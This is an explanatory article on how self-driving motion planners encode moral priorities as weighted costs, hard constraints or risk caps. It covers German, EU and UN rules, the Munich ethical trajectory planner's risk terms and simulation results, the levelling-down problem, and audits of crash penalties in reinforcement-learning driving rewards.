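# Encoding moral priorities as costs or hard constraints in continuous control

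## How a motion planner works and which priorities it is asked to respect

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that computes where the car will go over the next few seconds, and how fast. Many times a second, it takes in an estimate of the surroundings and outputs commands for steering, braking and acceleration. Most planners choose these commands by optimization, which means they select the motion that scores best on a formula written by engineers, out of those the car could carry out. Drones, warehouse robots and robot arms often use the same method.

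Everything the engineers care about has to enter that formula or the conditions attached to it, including moral requirements such as protecting people before property or before saving time. Engineers have done this in four main ways. They can attach a large penalty to harm and weigh it against the other penalties. They can forbid certain motions outright. They can rank the requirements, so that a lower one counts only between options that tie on everything above it. Or they can cap the probability of harm. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared penalties with consequentialist ethics and prohibitions with deontological ethics. All four methods may produce the same driving on an empty road, but they differ when the car cannot satisfy every requirement at once.

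### From an estimate of the world to a steering command

Planning starts from the *state*, a short list of numbers that describes the car at one moment: its position, heading and speed, for instance. The *control inputs* are the quantities the software can set, which in a car means brake, throttle, steering and gear. A model of the vehicle connects the two. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of how planners cope with sensor faults and sudden moves by other drivers, use a model that in simplified form reads

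x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

where x is the state, u the control input and k a counter of time steps. Given the state now and the inputs now, f predicts the state a moment later. Applying f again and again produces a *trajectory*, a planned path with a speed at every moment. The *planning horizon* is the stretch of time that the trajectory covers, usually a few seconds. Engineers call the car that does the planning the *ego vehicle*, to tell it apart from the rest of the traffic.

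A *cost function* gives each trajectory one number, and the planner looks for the trajectory with the smallest. Gerdes and Thornton's introductory example is a car that should follow a desired path without jerking the wheel:

J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

In the first sum, e(i) is the distance between the car and the desired path at time step i. The second sum adds up the changes in the steering angle δ from one step to the next. C₁ and C₂ are *weights*, multipliers that set how much path error the planner allows in order to avoid a given amount of steering.

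Changing the weights can change which correction the planner selects. For example, over three points in time, a sharp correction leaves path errors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 m and changes the steering angle by 6 degrees in all. A gentle correction leaves errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 m and needs only 2 degrees. With C₁ = 10 on the squared path errors and C₂ = 0.1 on the steering change, the sharp correction has a cost of 2.6 + 0.6 = 3.2 and the gentle one 5.0 + 0.2 = 5.2, so the planner selects the sharp one. If C₂ is raised to 1, the totals become 8.6 and 7.0, and the planner selects the gentle one. As Gerdes and Thornton observed, engineers can set weights to match real costs, such as wear on the steering actuators, or tune them until they like the way the car drives. The mathematics is the same when one of the terms measures the distance to a pedestrian, but the choice of weight then has a moral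 meaning, even if the engineer did not intend one.

A *constraint* is a condition on the trajectory and adds nothing to the sum. Some constraints come from physics, such as engine power, braking capability and turning radius. Others are boundaries that the designers choose, such as staying clear of pedestrians or not crossing a double yellow line. The planner handles both kinds with the same mathematics. Every accepted trajectory must meet a *hard constraint*, even if that raises the total cost, but a trajectory may violate a *soft constraint* at a penalty. Constraints can also change with circumstances. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an obstruction hides part of the road, and the set of permitted states shrinks because someone may be behind it, even though the car handles as before.

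*Model predictive control*, or MPC, runs these pieces in a loop. The planner computes a whole trajectory, say five seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. The car carries out only the first step, measures its surroundings again, and makes a new plan from the new state. Each new measurement lets the planner correct for its model, which is never exact, and for unexpected actions by other road users.

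The planner evaluates harms only up to its horizon, so a five-second plan does not account for a harm six seconds away. A car can satisfy every constraint for the whole of its plan and still finish too close to an obstacle, and too fast, to stop. The roboticists Fraichard and Asama call this an *inevitable collision state*, one from which every possible future trajectory leads to a collision, and Goodall (2014) adopts the term in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*. A common precaution is to require that the plan end inside a *control-invariant set*, a set of safe states from each of which some permitted input leads to another state in the set. A car that can always brake to a standstill in the clear road ahead is in such a set. This guarantee of safety beyond the horizon depends on the accuracy of the model f and the map of clear road.

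### Sampling, solving and learning

Planners differ in how they search for a good trajectory, and this affects how faithfully they carry out whatever priorities the engineers wrote down.

A sampling planner generates a batch of candidate trajectories, discards those that break a constraint, computes the cost of the rest and selects the one with the lowest cost. Goodall described a case with only three candidates. An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can veer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving one vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving two. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash in the unlikely event that the bus corrects its course and otherwise ends in a severe two-vehicle crash. Goodall's "primitive" objective function scores each candidate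 by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The probabilities are hard to compute, and assigning the severities is morally difficult because it puts death, injury and property damage on one scale. Goodall pointed out that a human driver makes this choice in the moment, whereas the car follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier.

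Other planners hand the whole problem to a numerical solver. The solver treats the inputs at every time step as unknowns and adjusts them together until the cost stops falling:

minimize J over u(0), …, u(N−1), subject to the vehicle model, the permitted states and the permitted inputs

A plan of fifty steps with one steering and one acceleration command per step has a hundred unknowns, so the solver can fit the trajectory to the formula far more closely than a planner that chooses from a fixed menu. But an obstacle in the lane splits the possible motions into separate families (pass on the left, pass on the right, stop), and a solver that improves a plan gradually may stay within one family and miss a better-scoring plan in another. Engineers therefore often use a coarse search to choose the family and a solver to refine the motion within it.

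Uncertainty about other drivers makes the problem even larger. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that optimize a tree of trajectories, which share an initial stretch and then branch depending on whether the neighbouring car cuts in. The exact problem, which includes every random event and every sequence of events, is intractable, so all practical planners solve an approximation. A proof that a planner respects some priority therefore applies to the approximated problem.

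A learned policy is a neural network that maps sensor data, raw or processed, to a trajectory or directly to control inputs. Engineers train it to imitate recorded human driving, or by trial and error in simulation against a reward, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. The network need not compare any costs once the car is on the road. Its priorities took effect during training, and an engineer cannot read them off the finished network like weights in a formula. One remedy is to add a supervisor after the policy. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the supervisor takes the ordinary controller's proposed command and alters it where necessary to keep the car inside a safe set. The learned policy then determines the driving style, while the supervisor enforces any constraint that has to hold.

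### What ethics codes and laws require

Official texts on automated driving rarely mention weights or constraints, so engineers have to translate the priorities in them into one or the other, depending on the kind of priority. Under a strict order, no gain on a lower requirement can make up for a loss on a higher one, whereas under a trade-off a large enough gain can. A tolerable-risk standard sets a level of danger that the vehicle must stay below and leaves manufacturers free to make their own choices within that limit. Most of the texts mix these forms or don't specify which one applies.

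The best-known code comes from the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives. Its rule 2 appears to set a strict order of priority: "The protection of individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations." But rules 2 and 3 also set a tolerable-risk standard. Rule 2 ties licensing to a "positive balance of risks" compared with human driving, and rule 3 accepts risks that technology cannot remove, provided that the balance is positive.

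Rule 7 covers hazards that remain unavoidable despite every precaution. It gives saving human lives "top priority" in a "balancing" of legally protected interests, and it requires makers to program vehicles to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. This wording leaves unclear whether the interests are ranked or weighed against each other, but the commission's commentary settles on a ranking. It gives human life "unconditional priority" when harm is unavoidable and always prefers damage to property over injury. It also ranks highly developed animals between people and property, so when no person is in danger, protecting them comes before avoiding simple damage to property.

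The commission had doubts about Rule 7, which ranks injury strictly above property damage. Property damage can include an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, either of which may then injure people. A planner would have to predict these later injuries to apply the ranking correctly. The commission kept the rule because it considered it technically feasible and thought it offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases. This practical defence of a strict order is weaker than the word "unconditional" suggests. Rule 7 also doesn't mention probability, so it leaves open how to compare a small chance of a light injury with certain and heavy damage.

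The commission set almost no priorities between one person and another. Under rule 8, a genuine choice between lives cannot be standardized in advance. Rule 9 forbids distinctions by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". For everyday driving, rule 5 calls for a defensive style that poses "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users", meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body around them. Taken literally, this would require a car never to go near them. On whether drivers may overrule the system, the commission wrote, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." The document therefore contains a strict order of priorities for emergencies, a balance of risks for licensing, and an open trade-off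 between safety and liberty.

Germany put part of this into law in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to some legal interest is unavoidable, the system must take account of how important each interest is, with human life as the highest priority, and it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Act fixes only this top priority, so an engineer could encode the importance of the other interests as weights or as further ranks. The section is stricter about traffic law. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal-risk state, which usually means stopping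 somewhere safe.

The European Commission's group of fourteen independent experts took a more statistical view in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The first of their 20 recommendations is that automated vehicles must not increase physical harm compared with a benchmark drawn from conventional driving. No category of road user may end up worse off than under that benchmark, and benefits such as less congestion do not count as compensation. The requirement applies separately to every new model and software update, so a maker cannot average a dangerous version against a safe one. This amounts to a hard constraint on a fleet's record over many journeys, which a planner cannot check when working out a single manoeuvre.

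Recommendation 4 comes closest to something a planner could apply directly. Because traffic rules serve safety, a car may sometimes have to break one, for example by mounting a kerb to let an ambulance through, but it may not do so for comfort or efficiency. This ranks safety first, traffic rules second, and comfort and efficiency last. Gerdes and Thornton had earlier suggested that automated cars might treat the rules of the road as costs to weigh against mobility, as human drivers do when they cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car. A planner built on that suggestion would breach Recommendation 4 each time it crossed the line merely to keep moving.

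The expert group accepted redistributing risk to protect vulnerable road users. Under Recommendation 5, if cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road, cars may have to slow down near them and give them more space, even if this leaves less space for others, as long as the total harm to those others does not rise. Recommendation 6 treats crash dilemmas as an extreme case of the same risk management. A car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car has followed the principles all along and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation. The group declined to list whom to spare, so moral priorities apply mainly to the thousands of ordinary decisions about speed and distance before a crash, rather than to the last half-second.

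The European Commission (2022) then issued binding rules in Regulation 2022/1426, which sets out how authorities approve the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Its technical annex prohibits weighting people by personal characteristics when human life is at risk whichever way the car goes. It also prohibits makers from prioritizing the lives of people inside the vehicle over the lives of those outside. Both provisions restrict the cost function a maker may use without specifying one.

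Tolerable risk is the dominant idea at the United Nations, where a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted a draft global regulation in January 2026. Its central principle, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), is that a system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft sets no single bright-line measure of performance and relies instead on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to bring to market. A draft interpretation in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain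 how they apply it, and no single approach is presumed better, so a manufacturer could comply using either weighted costs or strict ranks.

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the rules in June 2026, with support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would enter into force in about a month. The version under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, draft Regulation 185, will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to that agreement on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it is still pending in early December 2026.

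Britain has set a similar standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and road safety in Great Britain improves. These principles also concern results on the road and do not rank the terms inside a planner.

A maker can comply with nearly all of these texts and still have to decide for itself how much delay a car should accept to keep a little further from a cyclist. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about crash dilemmas, which often arise where the law gives no answer or an incomplete one. The gap is wider in ordinary driving, where nobody is about to crash and the planner constantly trades small risks against small delays.

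### A car passes a cyclist

A car is about to pass a cyclist on a two-lane road. It should leave the cyclist at least 1.5 m of space, the minimum under German traffic law in built-up areas. Passing closer would save time, because the car would not have to wait for a break in the oncoming traffic.

The *shortfall* is how far the car's distance from the cyclist falls below 1.5 m. It can range from 0 to 1 m, where the car leaves only half a metre. Each metre of shortfall reduces the cost of delay by 4 units, and smaller shortfalls reduce it proportionally less. The planner uses these units to add up costs, and they have no meaning outside the formula. The car's sensors locate the cyclist with an error whose standard deviation is 0.3 m, so if the errors follow the usual bell curve, about one measurement in three is off by more than 0.3 m. The figures are invented round numbers. The planner is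 meant to put the cyclist's room before the passenger's time.

Let H be the amount by which a trajectory violates the higher requirement, here the shortfall, and L the amount by which it violates the lower one, here the delay. A *priority reversal* occurs when the planner selects a trajectory even though another available trajectory has a smaller H and a larger L. A planner keeps a strict priority if it never does this. If parked cars leave no way to pass with 1.5 m and the car can no longer stop behind the cyclist, it keeps the priority by leaving as much room as it can. If a text permits a trade-off, keeping the priority means staying at the intended rate of exchange, and under a tolerable-risk standard it means staying below the set level.

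H must measure the actual shortfall on the road, because a planner may calculate a 1.5 m gap to a cyclist but leave only 1.2 m. Since a planner can pass every offline check and still fail in traffic, each way of encoding a priority needs to be put through three tests.

*Optimization pressure* is how thoroughly a search or a training process looks for whatever scores best under the written objective. Suppose a planner's formula checks the gap to the cyclist at only ten instants, much as the path-following formula above measures error only at chosen points. A planner that compares twenty candidate trajectories may never find one that exploits this loophole, so it appears to respect the priority. A stronger solver using the same formula may find a trajectory that gets too close to the cyclist between two checks.

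*Sensor error* can give a sound formula the wrong inputs. The 0.3 m in the cyclist scene represents the simplest kind, a noisy position. Gerdes and Thornton drew attention to another kind, in which object-recognition software misclassifies an object or misses a person's posture or the direction they are facing. If the software mistakes a cyclist for a traffic sign, any rule specifically protecting cyclists has no effect.

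*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which engineers tuned or trained a system and those in which it is used. Bonnefon and colleagues warned against comparing the safety record of vehicles tested in fine weather with that of people who drive in all weathers. A weight tuned in fine weather may likewise be unsuitable in other conditions. The exchange of 4 cost units per metre may suit a quiet suburb but produce quite different passes on a road where traffic is heavier and waiting has a higher cost. Zheng and colleagues found that planners typically use formal guarantees to protect against physical hazards, but still rely largely on testing to protect against situations unlike anything in the design data.

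## Weighted cost terms and the exchange rates they imply

In a weighted cost function, every pair of terms has an exchange rate. If C₁ measures danger to people and C₂ measures lost time, the planner minimizes

J = w₁ · C₁ + w₂ · C₂

One more unit of danger (C₁) leaves J unchanged if time (C₂) falls by w₁/w₂ units. This ratio is the exchange rate between the two costs, so the planner accepts one more unit of danger only if it saves at least w₁/w₂ units of time.

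### The cost terms of the Munich planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), at the Technical University of Munich, developed one of the most detailed ethical cost functions for cars. Their paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a sampling planner that estimates the risk each candidate trajectory poses to every nearby road user. The planner first screens the candidates against a cap on risk, then adds up costs for risk, comfort and mobility (progress towards the destination).

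Risk here means the probability p of a collision multiplied by the harm H it would cause. A neural network predicts each road user's position as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely path, and the planner calculates p as the share of that distribution that falls inside the space the car will occupy. H ranges from 0 for a collision that hurts nobody to 1 for the greatest possible harm. It includes only injuries to people, so property damage adds nothing to the risk cost.

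The harm calculation starts from the change in velocity that a collision forces on road user A when it meets road user B:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one road user relative to the other, and the fraction in front of it gives the lighter one the larger change in velocity. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 m/s hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 5 m/s and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. Their relative speed is 10 m/s, and the collision changes the cyclist's velocity by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s.

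A logistic function, which has the shape of a stretched S, then converts Δv into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to a United States crash database, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The coefficient c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is the estimated probability of an injury of grade 3 ("serious") or higher on a standard medical scale. The group chose not to rank death against a lifelong disability, so two crashes with the same chance of a serious injury receive the same H, even if one is far more likely to kill.

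The probability of hitting a particular person changes along the trajectory, and the values at successive moments are not independent. The planner therefore takes the highest value of p · H along the way as that person's risk, R_i. For n road users, it combines these risks in four terms:

- Total risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n
- Equality: J_E = the average of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of road users
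- Worst-off: J_M = (the largest H_i)^γ, with γ at least 1
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + r_nR_n, with each r_i at least 0 and below 1

The worst-off term, which the group traces to the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the gravest possible harm, however improbable. The exponent γ scales the term down because the harm is not multiplied by a small probability and would otherwise dwarf the other terms. In the responsibility term, r_i measures how much a road user is to blame for the danger. It rises if the person breaks a traffic rule, or is following another vehicle and could have kept a greater distance. Drivers of motor vehicles always have at least a small r_i, because heavy vehicles bring most of the danger into traffic.

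The 2022 preprint contains a misprint where it puts the four together. It prints the total-risk term a second time, with a minus sign, in the place where its text describes the responsibility term. Read literally, the two would cancel and total risk would drop out. In his dissertation, Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the formula as

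J_Risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − (w_B / n) · J_R

The total-risk term now weights each person's risk by 1 − r_i. If a pedestrian crosses on red and has an r_i of 0.3, the planner counts 70% of that pedestrian's risk. The preprint lacks the division by n, which would make the weight w_B · (1/n − r_i). With two road users and an r_i of 0.6, that weight is negative, so the planner would lower its cost by putting the offender in more danger. Geisslinger states that punishing people is not the aim, and the corrected formula removes this incentive from the total-risk term.

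Each of the first three principles gives odd results on its own, which is the main argument for combining them. In one of Geisslinger's examples, minimizing total risk means giving one person a 50% chance of maximum harm and the other no risk, rather than giving each a 50% chance of harm 0.6. Under equality alone, certain maximum harm to two people is better than a 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one of them. Under the worst-off principle, certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 are better than a 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each person.

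### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner, with all its principles weighted equally, on 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimizes only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks that each planner produced, since nearly all the others were close to zero. The ethical and selfish planners both lowered risk for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, but other road users, especially vulnerable ones, faced much less risk than they did with the selfish planner.

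The dissertation repeats the comparison with weights from a survey and adds three planners that each follow a single principle. It reports the harm from all simulated collisions, added up over the 2,000 scenarios:

| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Of these, vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
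| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Because H is the probability of a serious injury, these sums are roughly expected numbers of serious injuries. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one has about half an injury more in its own car and about two fewer among pedestrians and cyclists. This is the intended shift, but the difference comes from only a handful of crashes. Most of the benefit for vulnerable road users comes from counting their risk. The planner that minimizes total risk without fairness terms protects them almost as well as the ethical one (1.58 against 1.50) and has the lowest total harm.

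The worst-off principle does badly on its own. It leaves vulnerable road users with more harm than the selfish planner does, and almost as much total harm as the planner that ignores risk. This fits Geisslinger's warning that ignoring probability leads a planner to avoid a very unlikely disaster by accepting more likely crashes that are only slightly less severe.

The survey obtained the weights from nine questions in which participants chose between two ways of distributing risk across two people. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of harm 0.6 and leaves the second safe. Option B gives the first a 70% chance of harm 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of harm 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 in both options. Inequality is 0.4 higher in option A and the worst possible harm is 0.4 higher in option B, so anyone who chooses B gives equality more weight than the worst-off.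 The nine answers narrow down a person's three weights. The averages for 247 people were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality.

Most of the participants were German men in their twenties, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus. The weighted sum described their views fairly well. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights agreed with all nine answers, compared with about 7% expected from random answering. But the meaning of a weight depends on the units of its term. The questions used the worst harm directly, whereas the planner raises it to the power γ. Unless γ is 1, the exchange rate in the car differs from the one the participants endorsed.

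The survey also left out the exchange rate that matters most in ordinary driving, between overall risk and speed. Geisslinger found that weight by experiment and kept it fixed. In one scene, the car follows a slow scooter while trucks approach in the other lane. With no cap on risk, the planner overtook because the gain in speed outweighed the added danger. It also accepted more risk the further the car fell below its target speed. An exchange rate can therefore change during a journey while the weights stay the same. For example, if a planner penalizes the square of the shortfall in speed, a car that is 8 m/s too slow accepts about four times as much danger for the same small gain in speed as a car that is 2 m/s too slow.

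The simulations have other limits. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so a vehicle behind could slowly run into it. Geisslinger and colleagues left out the responsibility term because this would make any test of it meaningless. The scenarios also do not represent typical traffic, since many are deliberately critical. The collision probabilities account only for errors in predicting other road users' movements, not for errors in detecting them. As of February 2023, the university had validated the planner only in simulation and was planning road tests with a research vehicle, according to TUM (2023).

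Other groups have since reused the terms with their own weights. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) added a cost for the sum of all risks and changed the prediction network. Across 2,000 scenarios, total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. They suspected the new term's weight was too high, but the cause is uncertain because they also changed the network. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies the total-risk, equality and worst-off terms to a learned policy, again with a selfish mode for comparison.

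### When equality makes someone worse off

The equality term can make the planner choose more danger for one person even though nobody else benefits. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways. In the first, the passenger's risk is 0.010 and the cyclist's 0.030. In the second, both have a risk of 0.030. Leaving out the worst-off and responsibility terms and giving the other two a weight of 1 each, the costs are

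First option: J_B + J_E = 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.040

Second option: J_B + J_E = 0.030 + 0 = 0.030

The planner selects the second option, which triples the passenger's risk without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and Derek Parfit made it a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

The cause is the ratio of the weights. If the passenger's risk rises by a small amount d and stays below the cyclist's, the average risk J_B rises by d/2 and the difference J_E falls by d. The cost changes by

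(w_B / 2 − w_E) · d

which is negative whenever w_E is greater than half of w_B. The threshold is the same for any number of road users. With n of them, raising the lowest risk by d adds d/n to J_B and takes 2d/n off J_E, so the planner again gains if w_E exceeds w_B/2. For a person who bears some responsibility the threshold is lower still, at (1 − r_i) · w_B/2. The worst-off term offers no protection if the extra risk comes from a more likely collision rather than a more harmful one, because it ignores probability.

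In the planner's defence, the survey weights stay well below the threshold. They give equality about 0.22 times the weight of total risk, so the planner chooses the first option. The equal weights of the 2022 experiment exceed the threshold. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (Wei and Wang, 2024) also gives three such terms equal weights, and its formula counts each pair of road users twice, which makes levelling down even more attractive. In both formulas, equal weights allow a gain in equality to outweigh pure harm, even though they look neutral.

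One could also reply that the levelled-down option wins only when the alternatives are poor. A third trajectory that gave each person a risk of 0.018 would cost 0.018 and beat both. A planner that compares many candidates will often have one like it, which makes levelling down rarer. It can still happen, though, because a narrow road may offer no such candidate.

A philosophical egalitarian might say that the second option is better in one respect, equality, but worse overall. But the planner only ranks options overall, and above the threshold it ranks the second one higher. This would be hard to reconcile with the European expert group's position that cars may shift risk away from cyclists only if total harm to the others does not rise. Here that harm rises without any benefit to the cyclist.

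Before calculating costs, engineers could avoid the problem by discarding any candidate that is worse for someone and better for nobody. They could also replace the equality term with the sum of the squared risks. This gives 0.0010 for the first option and 0.0018 for the second, so the planner keeps the passenger safer. Sharing the same total risk equally still lowers the cost, because risks of 0.020 each give 0.0008. Squaring gives priority to people at high risk and never lowers the cost when anybody's risk increases.

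The equality-only planner in the table came close to levelling down on a large scale. Compared with minimizing total risk, it increased harm to people in its own car by 5.42 units and reduced harm to everyone else by 0.08. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 0.69, but harm to people in other vehicles rose by nearly as much.

### Whose risk the cost function counts

Each person whose risk enters the sum also has a weight, and leaving someone out is the same as giving that person a weight of zero. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a planner switches from the automated car's view of a collision's risk to the other road user's. The two can differ because one party would be hurt more, or because one party knows less about what the other is about to do. For example, a driver with an automated car in the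 blind spot is very uncertain about what the car will do, even if the car has a perfect view of that driver.

They defined three risk costs over the planning horizon:

Egoistic: J_e = (w_R / N) · Σ γ(k) · R_car(k, o)

Altruistic: J_a = (w_R / N) · Σ γ(k) · R_other(k, o)

Collective: J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

The sums run over all N other road users o and all future time steps k. R_car is the car's risk from road user o, R_other is that road user's risk from the car, and γ(k) here discounts later time steps. The three formulas differ in the relative weight they give to these two risks. An egoistic planner gives other people's risk no weight, an altruistic planner gives its own passengers' risk no weight, and the collective planner trades the two one for one.

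The experiment covered 683 CommonRoad scenarios involving turns at T-junctions, merges and highway driving. The group ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times each with the collective and altruistic costs, assuming in turn that other road users had low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced the risk cost for others by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. In one left turn, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass. The altruistic planner had the worst total because it put its own car at considerable risk and often did little more for others than the collective planner did.

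Considering other people's view of the car did not always slow it down. In a merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict the car's movements well. It braked and took a wider gap further back when their uncertainty was moderate or high.

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the Munich planner neglects differences between road users in both injuries and uncertainty. The criticism holds for uncertainty, because the planner uses only its own predictions, but it is too harsh about injuries, because the planner's harm model assigns a cyclist and a car different harms in the same collision. Tolksdorf and colleagues also report other critics' objection that the planner's principles can directly oppose each other, as total risk and equality do in the levelling-down case.

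Their own results need some caution. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set the drivers' uncertainty by hand because there are hardly any models yet of how others predict an automated car. They also scored the planners with the same risk costs that the planners minimized, so it isn't surprising that the collective planner did well on collective risk. But the figures do show the size of the trade-off in these scenarios, where a modest increase in risk to the car reduced the risk to the people around it by a similar or larger percentage.

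### How many trips pay for one crash

Exchange rates between safety and progress are easiest to see in learned policies, whose designers publish their rewards as lists of numbers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested such rewards without training any policy. They reviewed 19 papers on driving by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward G of three imaginary drives: one in which the car stays parked, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to the destination, and one in which it arrives safely.

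Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash, but seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. This was typically because the reward for completing half the journey was larger than the penalty for the collision.

The group then asked how often a car could crash before a reward function would rate driving no better than staying parked. At this *indifference point*, the probability p of arriving safely satisfies

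G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Rearranged, this becomes

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

The right-hand side divides the loss from a crash by the gain from a successful trip. It is the number of successful trips that pay for one crash. To express it as a distance, the group used

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

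where the 0.5 accounts for the half trip before the crash. If a 10 km trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 900, nine successful trips pay for one crash. The reward function then approves of any policy that drives more than 95 km between collisions. To demand 500,000 km, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 5 million points. Few people who tune numbers by eye would arrive at a value like that.

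None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the most cautious one, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the group's estimate for such a driver and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues note that it shouldn't be held to real-world standards. All nine come from research papers published between 2017 and 2020, so they are weak evidence about the cars companies operate today. The more lasting finding is that all eight teams that described their design process had chosen weights by trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained policy drove acceptably.

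Small crash penalties have a practical use because a policy crashes constantly early in training, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, the policy may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers set the true penalty according to the risk people would accept in traffic, but begin training with a smaller one and raise it as the policy improves. This separates the exchange rate the car should have from the one that helps it learn. They also warn about implicit weights. A reward that omits passenger comfort gives it zero weight, and one that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts the same damage twice.

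*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), a later audit, found similar habits. Most of the papers it covers simply add up the terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. A plain sum still implies exchange rates, but they depend on the units the designer happened to use. Many of the papers apply the same penalty to every collision, so a scrape at walking pace is penalized as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Others set weights by hand, and none adapted the reward to the driving context. The review does not include indifference points, so it can't be used to tell whether crash penalties have grown since 2020.

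Abouelazm and colleagues also describe a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. It may drive into the obstacle because the penalties for lack of progress keep adding up while it waits. If the penalty is 1 point for each second of waiting and 100 points for a collision, crashing has the lower total penalty once the expected wait exceeds 100 seconds. These weights treat a collision as equivalent to 100 seconds of delay, though the designer may have intended 100 points as a severe penalty.

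### Options that no weights can select

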